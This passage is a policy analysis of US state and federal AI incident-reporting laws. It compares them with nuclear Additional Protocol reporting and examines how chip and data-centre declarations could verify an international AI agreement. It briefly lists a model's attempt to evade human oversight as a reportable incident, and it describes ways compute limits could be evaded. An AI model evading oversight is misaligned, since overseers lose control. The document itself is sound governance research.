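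From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in some cases. Large developers must also register and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Current state guidance requires these summaries every quarter. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

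New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI rules. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California has a similar exemption.

The registration rule doesn't cover every company that has to report. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents in New York, but it doesn't have to register. If it reports nothing, officials may not know that it was required to. BIS has the same difficulty with private nuclear laboratories, though an AI start-up may be easier to notice because it needs so much computing power.

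Both states also define incidents narrowly. Under New York's law, incidents include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, if either causes death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights but hurt nobody, the company would not have to report the theft on that ground. Biden's order instead asked every covered company how it protected its weights, so officials could have spotted poor security before a theft.

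Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, but it adds independent audits of companies' compliance with their safety duties, according to The Paypers. An auditor might find an incident in a company's records that the company did not report. The summaries in The Paypers and Mondaq mention no similar audit requirement in California or New York.

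The table compares the main reporting duties with the APR.

| | APR | BIS proposal (2024, never in force) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2006 Act, which implements the Additional Protocol | DPA and Executive Order 14110 | EU regulation | State statute | State statute |
| Trigger | Listed nuclear activities | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ per second | Training above 10²⁵ operations; serious incidents | Training above 10²⁶ operations, then incidents; revenue above $500 million for risk summaries | Same as California |
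| Recipient | BIS | BIS | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Frequency | Yearly; exports quarterly under NRC rules | Quarterly | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold; incidents without undue delay | Incidents within 15 days; regular risk summaries | Incidents within 72 or 24 hours; quarterly risk summaries |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from FOIA | DPA bars publication, with an exception for national defence | Officials must protect trade secrets; list of models is public | Incident reports exempt from public records law | Incident reports exempt from public records law |
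| Maximum sanction | $39,106 per willful violation; five years in prison | $10,000 and one year in prison for willful failure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Goes to an international body | Yes, through the U.S. declaration to the IAEA | No | No | No | No |

Only the APR supply information for a declaration to an international body. Among the AI regimes, the EU's comes closest, because the Commission collects reports on behalf of 27 countries. But the Commission is also the regulator, and companies report to it directly rather than through a national government.

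The state laws also collect different information. Under the Additional Protocol, a zirconium tube factory reports its capacity and output every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. California and New York mainly ask companies for incident reports and risk assessments. These could alert officials to a dangerous model, but they would not give a good national account of who is training large models and with how much computing power. BIS's proposal would have collected that information.

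### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want a law requiring AI developers to report to the federal government. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which reports would again go to the Commerce Department. The department would decide which models pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts by a model to evade human oversight and the theft of model weights among the reportable incidents, and mentions no requirement that the theft injure anyone.

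The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. Trahan's office said it would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

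By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

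### Why the 2023 order ended so easily

The executive order produced its first mandatory survey in 88 days, while the final nuclear rules came ten years after the United States signed the Protocol. An executive order is therefore attractive to a government that wants information quickly, especially about an industry that changes as fast as AI.

Biden's order was just as quick to end, and lasted less than 15 months. The DPA gave him the power to collect reports from AI companies but did not oblige his successor to use it. Companies have reported under the APR since December 2008, through four changes of party in the White House. The nuclear system also relies partly on an executive order, in which George W. Bush divided the work between agencies. But if a president revoked that order, the Act would still require one naming agencies to write and enforce the rules, and the United States would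 still owe the IAEA a declaration every May.

A final rule from BIS might have lasted somewhat longer. An agency normally has to propose the repeal of a rule, consider public comments and give reasons, which takes months and can lead to a lawsuit. But Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority with the president's agreement. Trump's party controlled both chambers in January 2025, so a rule that BIS finished at the end of 2024 could have been cancelled within weeks.

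One revocation is limited evidence about executive orders in general. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, and another president might have kept the reporting duty or let BIS finish the rule. The revocation left the DPA in place, so a later president could order the same reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing the law. Companies would then have to prepare for a duty that could disappear after the next election, and might reasonably put off paying for the staff and records it required.

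A statute is harder to undo, but it can still be replaced. California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026, and by July two members of Congress had introduced a bill that could replace it. In a system of international declarations, the other parties' expectations also matter. If the United States stopped collecting nuclear reports, the IAEA would notice when the next declaration was late or omitted whole categories. No foreign government or international agency was entitled to the AI reports, so Trump could end the duty to file them without breaking a promise to anyone abroad.

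## How far does the American system fit declarations by AI companies?

The American system would suit an agreement under which governments declare where AI chips are and how many each data centre holds. Congress could require the reports, one agency could collect them, and each report could be short. But the system's yearly timetable is too slow for AI, and its national security exclusion could keep most large data centres out of the declaration. No AI agreement requires such declarations yet, so this assessment is an inference from how the rules are used in the nuclear industry.

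### What companies would have to declare

Most proposals focus on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and they are easier to find and count than code or ideas.

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt development of AI that far surpasses humans. Owners would report their clusters to their own government. Each government would then give a new international body a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with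 serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days.

The draft would also regulate training. Before any run above 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100s about a week, the government would have to report the run and give the international body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, would be illegal.

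Scher and colleagues also outline an earlier, milder stage that looks much more like the Additional Protocol. The United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. The disclosures would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but would leave out model weights and algorithms.

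*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for use with AI. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must report. In Krawec's AI version, the developer or the data centre's operator would submit a confidential inventory of the centre's chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low because it would need an international body with the power to compel companies.

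An international AI body could get around that obstacle by relying on national laws to make companies report, as the IAEA does in the United States, but only in countries willing to pass and enforce such laws.

An inventory does not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest that data centres also keep a registry of their chips' work. Inspectors would check the registry, for example by repeating some of the work on trusted machines. The data centre would then have to show that too few chip-hours remained unaccounted for to carry out a forbidden training run. (One chip running for one hour is one chip-hour.)

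*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses similar accounting for projects that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. It points out that, as well as checking declared work, a verifier must establish that nobody has a hidden data centre.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would rely less on what companies declare. One scheme they describe would place special monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly verified data centre to check sensitive information without revealing it. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

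### The missing domestic law

Scher and colleagues deal most directly with how a government would make companies report. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the Commerce Department's regulations as precedents for making private companies comply with a treaty. They also cite the Model Additional Protocol, but as a precedent for interviewing staff during inspections.

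Other researchers leave much of the domestic step open. Krawec mentions the Additional Protocol's yearly reports but treats how safeguards agreements are implemented as outside her scope. Baker and colleagues note that a government "could constrain private companies" under an agreement, but they study methods of checking, not the organisations that would use them. Scher and Thiergart leave a closer analysis of domestic regulation to future work.

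The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, proposes that developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model. It mentions neither the Additional Protocol nor a national law requiring such notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists a history of the Model Protocol's negotiation in its references. Such a history covers bargaining between governments, while the American regulations set out what companies must do afterwards.

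### A list that officials can change

The 2006 Act leaves the list of reportable activities to regulations, and an AI law would need this flexibility even more. Training methods improve, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations a few years from now will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number of operations today. If Congress wrote a computing threshold for reporting into the statute, it would have to pass a new law each time the threshold became outdated.

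Even regulations may be too slow. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the international body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. BIS took more than three months to finalize its proposed nuclear regulations in 2008. If the international body lowered the threshold overnight, the United States could have to declare information that no American company yet had to report. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency issue temporary rules at once and take comments afterwards.

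Congress would also have to say clearly what the agency may demand. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If the law mentioned only "information on AI activities", a company might accept a duty to count its chips but challenge a demand for its training code.

### One office, with a larger staff

Having one agency collect reports should work for AI too. NRC licensees send their nuclear forms to BIS, even though they follow another regulator's rules. In the same way, California and New York could keep their own AI laws while companies sent the information for an international declaration to one federal office. BIS is an obvious candidate because it controls exports of advanced AI chips and has surveyed AI developers.

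The office's staffing needs depend on the reporting threshold. A threshold of 16 chips could cover many universities and medium-sized companies. Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips would cover far fewer, and they suggest that one of hundreds of thousands might be practical. In either case, the Commerce Department would need more than the two half-time employees it assigned to nuclear reports in 2023, especially if data centres reported every quarter.

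A higher threshold would save work but make evasion easier. Scher and Thiergart warn that a company or government could train a large model across several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A rule that counted each building separately might miss all of them. To prevent this, the agency would have to add up chips that one company controls or that work together, wherever they are.

### Short reports, but not once a year

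The nuclear forms require little detail, and a report on AI hardware could be equally brief. An operator could state the data centre's address, owner and electrical capacity, and the number and type of chips it contains. Such a report would resemble the zirconium tube factory's report of its output and capacity, and it would not reveal how any model works.

Training runs are harder to describe briefly than finished tubes, which an inspector can count. A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. The company could declare the number of operations and the dates of a run, but the government would need some way to check them. It would be sensible to put simple figures in the declaration and leave code and data at the data centre, where monitoring devices or supervised inspectors could examine them.

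AI declarations would need to be updated more than once a year. Under the nuclear timetable, other governments might not learn until May 2028 about a model that a company finished in June 2027. By then the company might have replaced the model and moved some of the chips to another state.

Different information could have different deadlines:

- a description of the building once, with later corrections;
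- the number of chips every 90 days;
- large training runs before they begin;
- major transfers of chips in advance, for which Scher and colleagues propose 14 days' notice.

More frequent reports have some precedent in nuclear safeguards. Krawec notes that states can use a separate voluntary scheme to send the IAEA information every quarter or month. Governments with nothing new to declare under the Additional Protocol must still submit a null declaration, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021). A similar rule for AI companies would make it possible to tell an unchanged data centre from one whose owner forgot to report.

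The government would have to speed up its own work too. It now has fifteen weeks to prepare the nuclear declaration, including the notice to Congress, and that is longer than a 90-day cycle. Officials could review each data centre thoroughly when it first enters the declaration, then update its figures without repeating the whole review. They would look again if the data centre took on sensitive work.

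### Secrecy after the agency receives the report

Congress could easily copy the exemption that protects nuclear reports from release under public records requests. But it would not stop a hacker, or a mistake like the 2009 publication of the draft nuclear declaration.

The risk is greater if many companies' reports sit in one database. A list of every large data centre, with its power supply and number of chips, could help a saboteur choose a target or show a foreign government how quickly the United States was expanding its computing capacity. An AI law would therefore need rules on storing and marking reports, penalties for officials who disclose them, and clear instructions for Congress. The agency could also collect only what it needs. If a count of chips is enough for the declaration, the agency need not store the chip owners' model weights.

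### Visits to a data centre

The American rule that a company may refuse a visit until officials obtain a warrant could apply to a data centre. The timing might also fit, because Scher and colleagues would give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, which is the usual notice for complementary access. They would allow up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country.

But their draft also requires continuous monitoring at declared data centres, by inspectors or cameras. The 2006 Act requires a separate notice for each visit, and an owner could refuse consent each time. Congress would need a different legal basis, perhaps a licence that lets a company operate a large cluster only if it accepts monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite the NRC inspectors stationed at commercial nuclear power plants and federal inspectors in slaughterhouses as precedents. The Supreme Court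 has recognised few industries in which officials can inspect without a warrant, so operators might still challenge such a licence.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a less intrusive method. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Random selection could also serve as the neutral plan on which a judge can base a warrant, as long as the AI agreement did not copy the Additional Protocol's ban on systematic checks.

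### A data centre with military customers

The national security exclusion is the hardest part to apply to AI declarations. Officials might be able to separate a control rod workshop from submarine work, but in a data centre the same chips might run a hospital's software in the morning and a Navy planning system in the afternoon. The operator can move work between racks without any physical change that an inspector could see.

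If officials applied the Defense Department's broad nuclear definition to AI, a single military customer could be enough to exclude a whole data centre.

Suppose, for illustration, that American companies own one million AI chips, that 900,000 of these are in data centres that do some military work, and that this work uses 5 percent of the 900,000, or 45,000 chips. The declaration would cover 95.5 percent of the companies' chips if officials excluded only those 45,000, but 10 percent if they excluded every data centre that does military work.

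Even a small exclusion matters if the agreement limits training. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the government excluded 3 percent of the chips, outsiders could not account for about 650,000 chip-hours. Running at half their top speed, the excluded chips could perform slightly more than 10²⁴ operations in those 90 days, enough to exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

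The United States can defend gaps in its nuclear declaration because it volunteered to make one. That defence would not work if it and China had both promised to limit AI training. China would presumably claim the same exclusion, and American officials would have no way to tell whether a closed data centre held ordinary military software or a forbidden training run.

Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. Scher and colleagues would also cover sensitive data centres, but with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit that other countries might consider the different treatment unfair.

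A narrower exclusion could protect particular information instead of whole places:

- The government would declare every large data centre and its total number of chips, but could withhold the names of military customers and the content of their work.
- Military work would run on a fixed group of chips in a closed hall, and the declaration would state how many chips the hall contained.
- The operator would limit the speed of connections between groups of chips in the hall and to the outside. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits promising because they would prevent efficient training across many groups while still allowing a model to answer text questions.
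- Each exclusion would expire after a set time unless the military justified it again, and the government would declare the total number of excluded chips.

Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices. Separate buildings would make these rules easier to apply, but they would also show foreign intelligence services where to look. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information.

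A closed hall with a declared number of chips seems the most workable compromise. It would reveal roughly how much computing power the military rented, but not what it was used for. The connection limits would also rule out some legitimate military work, such as training a large model for the Air Force. If a government insisted on secret training at that scale, no wording of the exclusion could preserve confidence in a limit on training. The government would have to accept some form of confidential checking or give up the limit.

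### An illustration with two data centres

Suppose an agreement requires each government to declare, every quarter, all data centres with more than 5,000 AI chips, and Congress has passed a law modelled on the 2006 Act but with a narrower exclusion. Suppose also that an American operator has one data centre in Ohio and another in Texas.

The operator reports that on 31 March 2029 it had 20,000 H100s in Ohio and 12,000 in Texas. It adds that 2,000 of the Texas chips are in a closed hall for the Defense Department. The agency checks the figures against chip sales, and the Defense Department reviews the Texas entry. The government then declares both data centres and the number of chips in each, and states that the Texas hall is closed to inspectors.

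In early June a foreign government questions the Ohio figure. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would need 14 megawatts, but satellite images of the power and cooling equipment suggest a larger installation. The query then passes through several hands:

1. The foreign government sends its question to the US government through the international body. It does not contact the operator.
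2. The agency writes to the operator. The APR would allow 15 days for an answer, but Scher and colleagues' draft requires a government to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The operator might therefore have only two or three days.
3. The operator must answer. It explains that it installed another 8,000 chips in May and gives the agency the delivery records. If it willfully refused, it would face a penalty.
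4. The agency checks the records and removes the supplier's name and the price. The government tells the foreign government that the March figure was correct and that the next declaration will include the new chips.

If the foreign government still has doubts, it can ask for a visit. The operator may refuse, and American officials would then need a warrant. A claim that the March report was wrong might not be enough to get one, because the delivery records support the report. A law that also allowed random visits to large data centres would give officials another basis for a warrant. The 14-day notice of chip transfers in Scher and colleagues' draft could have prevented the misunderstanding.

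The foreign government also asks what the 2,000 chips in the Texas hall are doing. The operator has no authority to decide whether to answer, because only the US government can invoke the exclusion. The Defense Department refuses to describe the work but offers a power meter reading and evidence that the connections are slow. The foreign government may find this insufficient, but it knows how many chips it cannot check.

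| Information | What the American agency receives | What the foreign government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Address and number of chips in Ohio | Full figures | Full figures |
| Number of chips in Texas | Full figures | Total, including 2,000 in the closed hall |
| Delivery records for the new chips | Copies | An explanation without the supplier or price |
| Work in the closed hall | Only what the Defense Department shares | A power reading and evidence of slow connections |
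| Civilian customers' names, model weights and code | Nothing | Nothing |

### Trade secrets, free speech and false reports

Companies would probably object first that declarations expose trade secrets. Such objections can be influential. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing its secrets. A government can reduce this fear by asking for quantities instead of designs, as the United States does on its nuclear forms. An address and a number of chips may interest a competitor, but they would not help it copy a model.

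This answer does not work for a rule that gives inspectors access to all training code and data. Scher and colleagues would supervise and log that access and forbid inspectors to remove any data, but a company could still fear that Chinese or American inspectors might remember what they saw. Methods that check code without showing it to anyone would be better, but researchers disagree about whether they can be made secure against governments. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert views on verification hardware range from believing it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to believing it is impossible.

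A company might also argue that compulsory reports violate the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to force people to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report a confidential count of chips would be much easier to defend, because the count is a fact about equipment rather than a position on a controversial subject. The company's argument would be stronger against a law that made it write an opinion on whether its model could endanger humanity, particularly if the government published the answer.

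Companies could also file false reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board stresses that reports by developers cannot replace outside checks. Such checks would be easier for AI chips than for private enrichment research, because very few manufacturers make the chips, and one company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues propose comparing owners' declarations with sales records and electricity use. If a distributor's records showed that an operator had received 10,000 chips but the operator declared only 6,000, the agency could ask what had happened to the other 4,000.

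These comparisons can catch a company that lies to its government, but they may not catch a government that lies to other countries. Officials who wanted to hide a data centre could leave it out of the declaration, even if its owner had reported it honestly. Other governments would then depend on satellites, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers to find it.

### What a rival government would see

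American companies might accept reports to BIS but object to China seeing the declaration. In nuclear safeguards, countries send their declarations to an international agency, the IAEA, rather than to each other. A safeguards text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbids the IAEA to give any state the information it obtains through safeguards, with three exceptions. The agency's governing board and staff may receive what they need to know, the board may decide to publish summary lists, and further details may be released if the states directly concerned also agree. Governments sit on the board, so the protection is not absolute, but a rival has no general right to read another country's declaration.

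Scher and colleagues' draft would remove this barrier. Their international body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. They argue that each country would insist on doing its own analysis. They may be right, but companies would then have to assume that a rival government knew everything they declared.

A compromise could give rivals each data centre's location and number of chips, and let only the international body's inspectors see more sensitive records. If the inspectors found an unexplained discrepancy, they could report it without handing over the records. Each government would have to trust the inspectors more than Scher and colleagues expect, but an American company would have much less reason to resist the law.

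### Could cloud providers report instead?

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, companies that run data centres for other businesses. A provider knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would have providers check that a developer had notified the authorities before giving it enough computing power for a large training run. It compares this check to banks' duty to verify customers' identities and airlines' duty to check passenger lists.

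A start-up that has never heard of the rules would then learn of them from its provider before it could begin a large training run. BIS has never solved the problem of reaching people who don't know the rules in nuclear research. The agency could also compare the developer's report with the provider's.

However, providers could not replace developers entirely. Some developers own their data centres, and some large providers develop models themselves, so the same company would write both reports. The Board acknowledges that a developer could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement.

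A developer could also avoid notice by splitting the work. Suppose the law requires reports of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer divides a run just over that size equally among three providers. Each provider would see only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and have nothing to report. The agency could catch this only if providers reported large customers at a much lower threshold and the agency added up their figures.

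Providers may also know little about what a customer's chips are computing. They can measure electricity and network traffic, but they may not be able to tell how many operations a training run used or what the finished model can do. The provider should therefore report the chips and how long each large customer used them, while the developer reports the training run. If the developer claimed to have used 5,000 chips for a month and the provider had billed it for 20,000, the agency would know which companies to ask about the difference.
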